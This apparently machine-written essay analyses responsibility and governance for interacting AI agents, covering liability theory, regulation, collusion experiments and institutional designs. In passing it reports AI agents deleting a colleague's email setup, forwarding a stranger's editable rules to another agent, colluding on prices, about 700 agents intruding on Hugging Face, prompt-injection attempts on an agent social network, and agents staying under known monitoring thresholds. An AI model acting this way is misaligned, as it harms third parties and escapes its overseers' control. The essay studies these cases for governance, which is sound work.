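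Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be at fault: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the framework that gave Ash such broad access, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, but the five aren't equally strong candidates. In an ordinary office, a person who pressed for the deletion of a colleague's email setup and approved it twice would answer for it first. The owner and the developers would come next, for making it possible.

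In a harder case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could keep editing. Ash later shared the link with another agent without being asked. If the second agent had followed the rules and damaged something, its owner would have faced damage caused by a stranger's instructions that someone else's agent had passed on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

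The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the study can't show how often such failures happen. The failures were also unusually easy to investigate, because the participants kept logs and could ask each other what they had done. People whose agents meet on the open internet would usually have neither advantage.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, better investigation cannot always solve the problem. They published a theorem in April 2026 about groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. For each type of outcome, an *attribution* gives each member $i$ a share of the responsibility, $\rho_i$. They think a legitimate attribution has to meet four conditions:

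- **Attributability.** Only members whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability.** A member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given the member's own action and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member gets more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The theorem applies only if the group contains a *mixed loop*, a circle of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Let $\hat{\Lambda}$ be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in mixed loops, and let $n$ be the number of members in the smallest such loop. No attribution can meet all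 four conditions if

$$\hat{\Lambda} > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes arise only from the loop. By attributability, nobody outside it can have a share in them.
2. Each member's prediction depends on what autonomous agents in the loop will do, so nobody can foresee such an outcome with a probability above $1 - \hat{\Lambda}$. By foreseeability, nobody's share can be larger than that.
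3. The $n$ members can therefore carry at most $n(1 - \hat{\Lambda})$ between them. Above the threshold this is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

For example, with three members and an autonomy of 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can carry at most 0.9, so at least a tenth is left unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga introduce the theorem with a hospital where an AI system reallocates ventilators against the physicians' protocol and a patient dies. They later model a simplified hospital with five physicians and three AI agents. A diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic agent. The diagnostic agent's autonomy is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the treatment agent's is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The lower figure is far below the threshold of about 0.667 for a loop of three, so the hospital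 can assign responsibility. The agent that allocates resources, the closest of the three to the AI in the ventilator story, doesn't count towards this result because its only loop contains no people.

Their model of a trading firm also falls below the threshold, at 0.621, and they have to raise the agents' autonomy to get an example above it. They chose all these figures for illustration. They also checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which tests the model's consistency but not whether it describes real organisations.

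The theorem excludes some of the cases that cause the most concern. It doesn't cover loops made up only of AI agents, such as the one that removed the alarms, unless a person takes part, perhaps a manager who revises the seller's instructions each week. It also assumes that feedback dies down until the loop settles, so it leaves out cases like the Amazon booksellers, whose prices grew with every round.

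Two of its steps are also doubtful. The foreseeability condition treats a small probability of harm as a small responsibility for it. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in a hundred chance of killing someone, and does. The condition would limit the driver's share of responsibility to 1 percent, but courts and ordinary people would hold the driver fully responsible, because the danger was plain enough to require care. A cap like this would leave responsibility unassigned even in many accidents that involve no AI.

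The other doubtful step is excluding everyone outside the loop of agents. The landlord is outside it but wrote one agent's instructions, and different instructions would have led to a different purchase. Deployers and developers usually affect the outcome in this way, so the theorem doesn't show that they have no share in it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also maintain that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. This is true partly by definition. In their model, a tool that helps a supervisor understand an agent's beliefs lowers the agent's autonomy, so it can't help while autonomy stays fixed. Outside the model, that understanding is what one would want the tool to provide.

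### What strict liability gives up

*Strict liability* makes someone pay for a certain kind of harm even if they took reasonable care. Many legal systems apply it to people who use explosives or keep dangerous animals, and to manufacturers of defective products.

Strict liability gives up one of the four conditions, foreseeability. It can keep the other three, since the defendant must still have contributed to the harm, its share isn't trivial, and the shares can add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga construct such an attribution to show that the conditions are independent. In it, one member gets half of the responsibility although it could foresee the outcome with a probability of only 0.3. In the example where a tenth of the responsibility is left over, a legislature could assign that tenth to the marketplace or make the marketplace pay for everything.

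The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that victims must go without compensation. On compensation, it is better read as an argument for strict liability, though a weak one, given the doubts about its steps. The theorem still matters to people who want to divide blame, because most of them think blame should depend on what someone could foresee. If they accept the model, they have to leave some blame unassigned or limit the agents' autonomy.

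Under strict liability, the tenant would still have to show who contributed to the harm, and a legislature would first have to decide which companies the rule covers. A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software, but that may not be enough. A claimant must still show that a product was defective, and both the heater and the agents worked as designed.

### Rules for single systems and for agreements

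Regulators can also try to prevent harm before anyone needs to sue. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and assigns duties to their providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits AI agents badly. The Act works best when a system's boundaries are clear at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company's role is clear.

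One of their examples is an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Inspecting the system at Anthropic would have missed the failures at the *Journal*, because those failures depended partly on the people it dealt with. When several companies' agents interact, each agent's setting also includes other systems that can change at any time.

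Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems used in education or the administration of justice. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, agents that buy, sell or rank heaters would probably not count as high-risk. The Act mainly provides for supervision and fines, so the tenant would need another law to get compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

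Competition law has a different gap. In the pricing experiments, sellers' agents kept prices high without agreeing to. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices". Under both, competitors may generally watch each other's prices and respond independently. Rules against abusing a dominant position don't fit a market of several ordinary sellers.

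People who agree to fix prices are still liable when they use software to do it. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters sold on Amazon, after he and other sellers had agreed to set prices with an algorithm. The EU's Court of Justice went a little further in 2016, in a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system whose administrator had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless it had, for example, publicly distanced itself.

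That reasoning depends on someone knowing about the proposal. If one company's agent proposes a price to another's and no person reads the message, a court would have to decide whether the receiving agent's knowledge counts as its company's. If the agents never exchange a message, as in the pricing experiments, there is no proposal to know about. Lawmakers could instead prohibit certain pricing methods or results, but they would need to distinguish agents that have learned to punish price cuts from agents that are responding to a competitive market.

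### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

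Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the main allegations. About 700 agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. It wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

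OpenAI replied that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The case was a week old and the allegations had not been tested in court when The News International published *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) on 23 November.

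The state has a much simpler task than the tenant. It doesn't have to work out which of the 700 agents did what, or whether they formed a group with aims of its own, because OpenAI ran all of them. It also doesn't have to divide responsibility among OpenAI's engineers and managers, since it can sue the organisation. In its complaint, the state reverses Matthias's argument. It describes OpenAI as well aware that its models behave unpredictably, and argues that the company should therefore have supervised them more closely.

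Even with only one deployer, however, the records were not easy to get. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If an attorney general has this much trouble with one company, the tenant can expect more with three, because each holds only part of the evidence and has a reason to blame the others.

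## Changing the rules of interaction, and how much central authority that needs

Lawsuits come after the harm, but in the heater case the marketplace could have prevented it by requiring every gas heater on the site to come with an alarm. The landlord's agent would still have picked the heater, and the sellers' agents would still have set their own prices.

A rule like that needs someone who can impose it on everybody, so anyone who proposes to govern agents by changing the rules has to explain who will enforce them.

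### What rules can act on

Someone who can't dictate an outcome may still be able to set the rules of interaction: who may join, what agents may exchange, what is rewarded, how fast agents may act, what they must record, and who may halt or reverse a result. A deployer can set all of these rules for its own agents. Setting them for everyone's agents requires a platform, or an agreement that enough deployers follow.

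Rules about who may join a group matter most where a few agents can change what all the others do, as a single committed agent did in one version of the naming game. Whoever keeps the membership list has to check each agent that applies. The usual proposal is to give each agent a cryptographic identity that others cannot forge and tie it to a verified owner. The check fails if one owner can easily obtain many identities, or if rejected agents deal with members somewhere else.

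Rules about exchange cover messages, data and goods, and the operator of the shared channel has to enforce them. The operator can, for example, reject messages that don't fit a fixed format, although Reid and colleagues point out that two companies' agents may mean different things by the same "deadline" field. The operator also needs filters, because a message can contain hidden instructions for the agent that reads it. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But filtering messages won't stop sellers' agents from coordinating through their prices alone.

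Fees, fines and deposits change what an agent earns from each choice, and they need someone who can measure conduct and collect money. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests charging agents for adding text to a shared database, with a high fee for text that is 95 percent redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. Such a charge fails when redundancy doesn't match harm. An agent could pad a duplicate with novel nonsense to make it less redundant, and sometimes duplicates are useful.

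Speed limits set a minimum time between one agent's move and another's reply, and whoever processes the moves has to enforce them. If the Amazon booksellers could have changed prices only once a week, their book's price would have taken about a year to reach $23.7 million instead of seven weeks. Someone would have had more time to notice, but the price would still have grown without limit, because the product of the two pricing multipliers was above 1.

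Record-keeping changes what people can find out later, and therefore how careful deployers are beforehand. Each deployer can log its own agents' actions, but combining the logs requires a shared reference for each transaction and someone entitled to see both sides' records. In *taint tracing*, software tags each piece of data with its origin, and an investigator can follow a bad instruction back to its source if every company that handles the data keeps the tag.

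The power to halt an agent applies only to actions still in progress. A platform can suspend an agent, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes freezing one agent's task while the others carry on. But if the agent has already handed parts of its task to other agents, halting it won't stop those agents.

Reversing a result is harder. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its deployer to something with another organisation, the deployer can't undo it alone, and contracts and courts work at human speed. In 2016, for example, an attacker drained about 3.6 million units of the currency ether from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum network. Nobody was in charge of the network, so no company could cancel the transfer. Ethereum's developers reversed it only by persuading most of the network to adopt a new version of the shared record.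 Some users refused and kept the original record, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

### A written prohibition and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* tested whether changing what pays works better than telling agents what not to do. In each run, two firms made the same two products. One firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each could make up to 100 units a round in total. If the firms together made $Q$ units of a product, it sold at

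$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits, kept notes for itself, and could not send messages to its rival. The experiment compared three sets of rules:

- **No rules.** The firms had only their profit goal.
- **A written prohibition.** A notice in each prompt banned coordinating with competitors, dividing up the products and restricting output. It warned that someone might be monitoring, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it.
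- **Enforced public rules.** A program called the Oracle checked the market for four warning signs: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. A second program, the Controller, then applied a published ladder of penalties.

The penalties escalated from a warning to a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then to suspension from the market. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time, and a fined firm could work its way back to good standing by making both products again. Each round, the firm's prompt listed its own status and its rival's.

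GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each set of rules, for 90 runs per set and 270 in all.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) using two measures. *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, so it is 0.5 when the two firms split sales equally and 1 when one firm has them all. *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their average. The score depends on how far these measures exceed their values at the competitive benchmark, where neither firm could gain by changing only its own output.

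| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scored 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition made little difference on average. It lowered the Grok pair's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the GPT-5 Mini pair's from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the score for all six pairs. If the rules had no effect, all six scores would move in the same direction by chance only one time in 32.

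The threat of punishment was seldom enough by itself. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. *Institutional AI* gives the following condition for deterrence:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding for one round, $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and $S$ is the expected loss if it does. If collusion brings in $300 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least $1,200. But the formula counts only one round's extra profit, and in the runs with any enforcement, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. A firm that colludes for several rounds before being penalized keeps the extra profit from each, so the penalty has to be larger than the formula suggests.

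A bigger weakness is that the Oracle and the score are both based on concentration and specialisation. The Controller fined firms for specialising, firms received notices to diversify, and the researchers then measured whether they had. This is good evidence that language models respond to enforced penalties, but much weaker evidence that customers were better off.

Arithmetic with the experiment's own costs and prices shows that the score can mislead in both directions. At the competitive benchmark, each product sells for $63.33 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead settles on making 30 units of each product, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,500, yet the score is 0 because neither firm specialises. The Oracle might still notice that their outputs were unusually similar. In the earlier experiment that *Institutional AI* builds on, firms often settled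 on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the product that costs it less to make and 5 of the other, the price is $57.50. Customers then pay less than at the competitive benchmark, but the score is 4.

The profits raise a similar doubt. Two firms at the competitive benchmark would together earn $79,829 in about 28 rounds, and the earlier experiment lasted 50. If these runs were as long, the ungoverned firms earned far less than competitors would have, so it is hard to call their behavior successful collusion.

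*Institutional AI* acknowledges that the market was narrow, with two firms and no contracts or new entrants, and that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds. It calls for tests with three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

The Controller governed the market as a road authority governs traffic, by setting rules and leaving each firm to choose its own output. But it saw every unit that each firm sold, and it could suspend a firm or take its whole profit. The experiment therefore supports changing the rules where a body with those powers already exists, but it doesn't show how to govern agents without one.

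### Designs for a whole economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to apply such rules to very large groups of agents. They think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that trade skills. No single developer could then test the whole system before release. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, warned that an economy of AI agents was on course to emerge spontaneously, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

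They would have agents trade inside a controlled market with four layers of protection:

1. **Market design.** Monitored gateways separate the market from the open internet. A central directory ties each agent's identity to a legal owner. Agents put down deposits before risky tasks and forfeit them for misconduct. Automatic circuit breakers can slow one agent or pause almost everything.
2. **Baseline agent safety.** Each agent has to meet minimum standards before it joins, such as resisting manipulation and stopping on command.
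3. **Monitoring and oversight.** Software watches the whole market for collusion, spreading failures and groups that suddenly become more capable. Trained, independent people can step in.
4. **Regulation.** Liability law, technical standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements surround the market.

Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss. If each of the four layers independently missed 10 percent of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 would get past them all. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this depends on the layers failing for largely different reasons. That may be difficult to arrange, because deposits, monitoring and liability all depend on knowing who each agent belongs to. If the directory that records this is wrong in 1 percent of cases, as many as one event in a hundred could get past all three.

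The market also has to stay useful. An agent that can't affect anything outside the market is worth little to its deployer, but every gateway is a possible route for harm. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve actions with real consequences, though they accept that there could be too many agents acting for people to keep up.

They also disagree with *Institutional AI* about secrecy. They want to hide some of the conditions that trigger intervention, because agents could otherwise stay just below a known limit. *Institutional AI* publishes its rules so that firms can see how to comply and auditors can check each penalty. Hidden conditions are probably harder to evade, but a deployer that didn't know what had triggered a penalty would also find it harder to contest.

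Nobody has tested the four layers together. Tomašev and colleagues say many of the measures are not yet fully developed, and *Institutional AI* tests only a small part of the first layer. It is also unclear what would make deployers join. Safety checks take time and money, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more. That might work inside the market, but a deployer who finds the rules too expensive can trade outside it.

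*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts with agents that are already out in the world. Ruan's plan comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every lasting society has to do four things: secure resources, set and pursue common goals, coordinate its members, and preserve its values. Parsons divided each of these functions into the same four, which gives sixteen institutions, including counterparts of courts, legislatures and schools. Ruan divides them again into 64 functions and checks whether each one exists.

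Ruan applied this checklist to the agents that people run with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Its users share add-on skills through a public registry, and many of their agents post on Moltbook. He found at most about 12 of the 64 functions (19 percent) in place. Most of these were technical infrastructure. He found almost no active governance and no coordination between institutions.

Tomašev and colleagues design a market with controlled entry, whereas Ruan lists sixteen institutions that an agent society would need without such control. His list can identify missing institutions, but it doesn't show that adding them would help. He attributes security failures, such as 1,184 malicious skills in the registry, to their absence, but careless checking of uploads might explain the failures just as well. One of the sixteen, "kinship and socialisation", may be unnecessary in an agent economy.

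Ruan accepts the serious objection that Parsons assumed societies tend to hold together, whereas deceptive agents would treat institutions as obstacles to get around. He therefore offers the scheme as a specification rather than a prediction, and says enforcement has to withstand agents that try to defeat it. He considered building on political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work but thought it focused too much on particular arrangements of rules. That focus may be an advantage, because her conclusions come from institutions that lasted, whereas his sixteen come from a theory.

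### Rules made by the people who live under them

Ostrom studied *commons*, which are shared resources that people can use up, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had kept their commons in good condition, in some cases for centuries, without following the standard advice to put it under state control or divide it among private owners.

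One of her cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had fought over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a rotation. Each September they listed everyone entitled to fish and every usable site, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good sites. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisher who was due a good site would notice anyone who had taken it.

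The state supported these rules, though it didn't write them. The fishers deposited the agreed list with the mayor and the local police, and national law gave their cooperative some standing to make local arrangements. Ostrom and her colleagues called this kind of order *polycentric*, meaning that several bodies make rules at different levels and none directs all the others.

She found eight conditions that most of the lasting arrangements met. The table shows whether two of the arrangements for AI agents meet them. The entries are judgements, since nobody has run this comparison as a study.

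| Ostrom's condition | Agents on one platform | Agents with no shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Met, if accounts are hard to fake | Not met: anyone can start an agent or copy one |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possible | Difficult, since one standard has to serve many uses |
| Users can help to change the rules | Seldom: the operator writes the terms | Partly, through standards bodies |
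| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Not usually: the monitor answers to the operator | Not met: each deployer sees only its own dealings |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Easy to provide | Weak: a banned agent can return under another name |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Only if the operator provides them | Mostly courts, perhaps in another country |
| Outside authorities respect the right to make rules | Usually, within the law | Uncertain: rivals who agree on rules may break competition law |
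| Small systems nested inside larger ones | Rare | Possible, if standards build on one another |

Agents with no shared platform are least able to meet Ostrom's conditions on boundaries, monitoring and penalties, and her other conditions are of little use without these. Ostrom's communities were also small and settled. The largest had about 15,000 people, many of whom expected their children to use the same land or water, so they had much to lose from a bad reputation. An agent that its deployer can delete at any time has no comparable stake in its reputation.

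Her conditions look more promising if they apply to the deployers. A few hundred freight companies that expect to deal with each other for years could keep a membership list, share records and suspend a company whose agents cheat. The companies would stay answerable even if their agents changed.

However, Ostrom's conditions protect the people inside an arrangement much more than anyone outside it. A price-fixing cartel could meet them fairly well, along with Callon's two measures of stability. For example, a freight companies' association might effectively stop its members' agents from cheating each other while the companies' customers paid more. Protecting those customers would take an authority that doesn't answer only to the members.

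### Whether safety needs a hierarchy

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who shares much of Perrow's analysis of accidents, also thinks that safety emerges from interaction. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that nobody can tell whether a valve is safe by examining it alone, because its safety depends on the plant around it. But she draws a different conclusion from Ostrom's. She argues that something has to keep those interactions within safe limits, and she describes a hierarchy that runs from legislatures and regulators through company managers to operators and machines. Each level sets limits for the level below and needs reports from it.

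A controller at any level needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and an accurate model of what it is controlling. The marketplace in the heater case could act by changing the rules and could observe the listings, but its goal was sales, and its ranking system didn't model the danger of carbon monoxide. More authority wouldn't have helped unless someone had also made the marketplace responsible for safety.

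The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, is a good argument for some kind of hierarchy. An air traffic controller told the crew of a passenger jet to descend. The jet's automatic collision-avoidance system then told them to climb, while the same kind of system on an approaching cargo plane told its crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either source of instructions could have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. International rules now make clear that the collision-avoidance system takes priority.

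That rule settled which instruction takes priority when two conflict, without putting anyone in charge of the whole sky. Several centres of authority can agree on such a rule among themselves. Leveson counts procedures, design and shared values as forms of control, so she doesn't mean military-style command either. This brings her fairly close to Ostrom, whose last condition also has levels within levels. The main difference is that users build authority from below in Ostrom's cases, while each level in Leveson's hierarchy gets its limits from the level above.

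Leveson's approach suits an insurer's claims pipeline very well, and a marketplace fairly well. It is harder to apply to agents that meet on the open internet, because no government at the top of the hierarchy has authority over all the deployers, although each deployer answers to some government.

### A sovereign or divided powers

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without "a common power to keep them all in awe" live in constant fear of each other, and so should give up some of their freedom to a sovereign who can make everyone keep the peace.

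Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, begin from Hobbes. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with full holds, so fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents face the same problem without the reputations and laws that restrain people. Well-behaved agents may lose to badly behaved ones, so people have to shape the conditions in which agents meet as well as train each agent well.

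That much is convincing, but it doesn't show that we need a single sovereign. A harbour authority with no other powers could turn the boats around by imposing a fine that outweighs the extra catch. The fishers at Alanya made their own rules without an outside authority, but those rules protected other fishers. Whales can't take part in making rules, so protecting them requires an outsider with some power over the boats.

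Some technical proposals also draw on Hobbes. According to *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026), the *Institutional AI* team uses him to argue for rules enforced from outside, since nobody can verify what an agent has privately committed itself to. *AgentCity* (2026) quotes his remark that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", but accepts that no single sovereign can enforce cooperation among agents across the internet. It proposes enforcement through *smart contracts*, which are programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. The DAO theft shows the risk of relying on these, because the attacker used the fund's code as written, and people had to decide outside the code whether the result should stand.

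Baronchelli thinks a few large platforms will most likely each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer that different institutions hold different powers, as in financial markets.

Exchanges, the industry's regulator, two federal agencies and prosecutors each handled part of the response to the Flash Crash, and none of them ran the whole market. Dividing powers this way means whoever makes a mistake doesn't also judge it, and someone who gets no help from one body can try another. But it can be slow, and each body may assume that another will act.

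Divided powers seem the better model for agents of different deployers, but they still need a good deal of central authority, because some body must have the powers before they can be divided. American exchanges and regulators get their powers from laws, and courts decide which of them has the last word. If a marketplace in one country and a registry in another disagreed about whether to reverse a thousand purchases, there might be no court with authority over both. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) denies that agents on the open internet form a society, because they share no rules and no way to resolve disputes. This is partly a matter of definition, but it does identify what makes powers hard to divide there.

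### Registries and platforms as new centres

A directory of approved agents may begin as a convenience. Once most deployers refuse to deal with unlisted agents, it becomes an obligatory passage point, and its operator can shut a company out of the market by deleting one entry. The operator still can't tell any agent what to buy, so it isn't a central controller in the full sense, but its power to exclude companies may be enough to make them comply with most of its demands.

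Economic pressure pushes in the same direction. *Exchanges*, a study of how financial exchanges organise themselves, finds that they strongly tend towards natural monopoly because trading has large economies of scale. Marketplaces for agents would probably have the same tendency, because buyers' agents go where the sellers are.

An arrangement that starts with shared ownership may not keep it. In 1970 Bank of America handed its credit card scheme to an association owned by the participating banks. The association solved a real problem of cooperation among the banks, and its success made it a centre. It became Visa, which sold shares to the public in 2008. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued Visa for monopolising the market for debit card payments, an allegation Visa denies.

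Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of capture. Their market needs some central enforcement, and a company or powerful group of agents that gained control of it could switch off the protections or use them against others. They call for ways to keep the governors accountable but don't design any.

A seller that loses its listing needs at least three things to challenge the decision: the reasons for it, someone independent to appeal to, and a remedy that arrives before the business fails. The governance log in *Institutional AI* would supply the reasons, since it links each penalty to the evidence. But the rules give a firm no way to argue that the Oracle was wrong. It can only change its conduct or wait for a warning or suspension to expire. Existing law helps a little. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms explain why they have removed a listing. The tenant in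 the heater case is worse off than a seller, because she has no account to appeal from.

Internet domain names offer a precedent for holding a registry to account. ICANN coordinates the names, and other bodies run the registries, which list the names with a particular ending. In 2019 the owner of the registry for .org, an ending many charities use, agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. Charities protested that the buyer might raise prices or censor sites. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to reject the sale, and ICANN rejected it two weeks later.

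The attorney general had influence because ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California, where that office supervises charities. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general was a forum that could question ICANN and impose consequences. A worldwide registry of AI agents would also have to be based somewhere, and officials there could hold it to account in the same way. But deployers and customers in other countries would then depend on officials they had no part in choosing.
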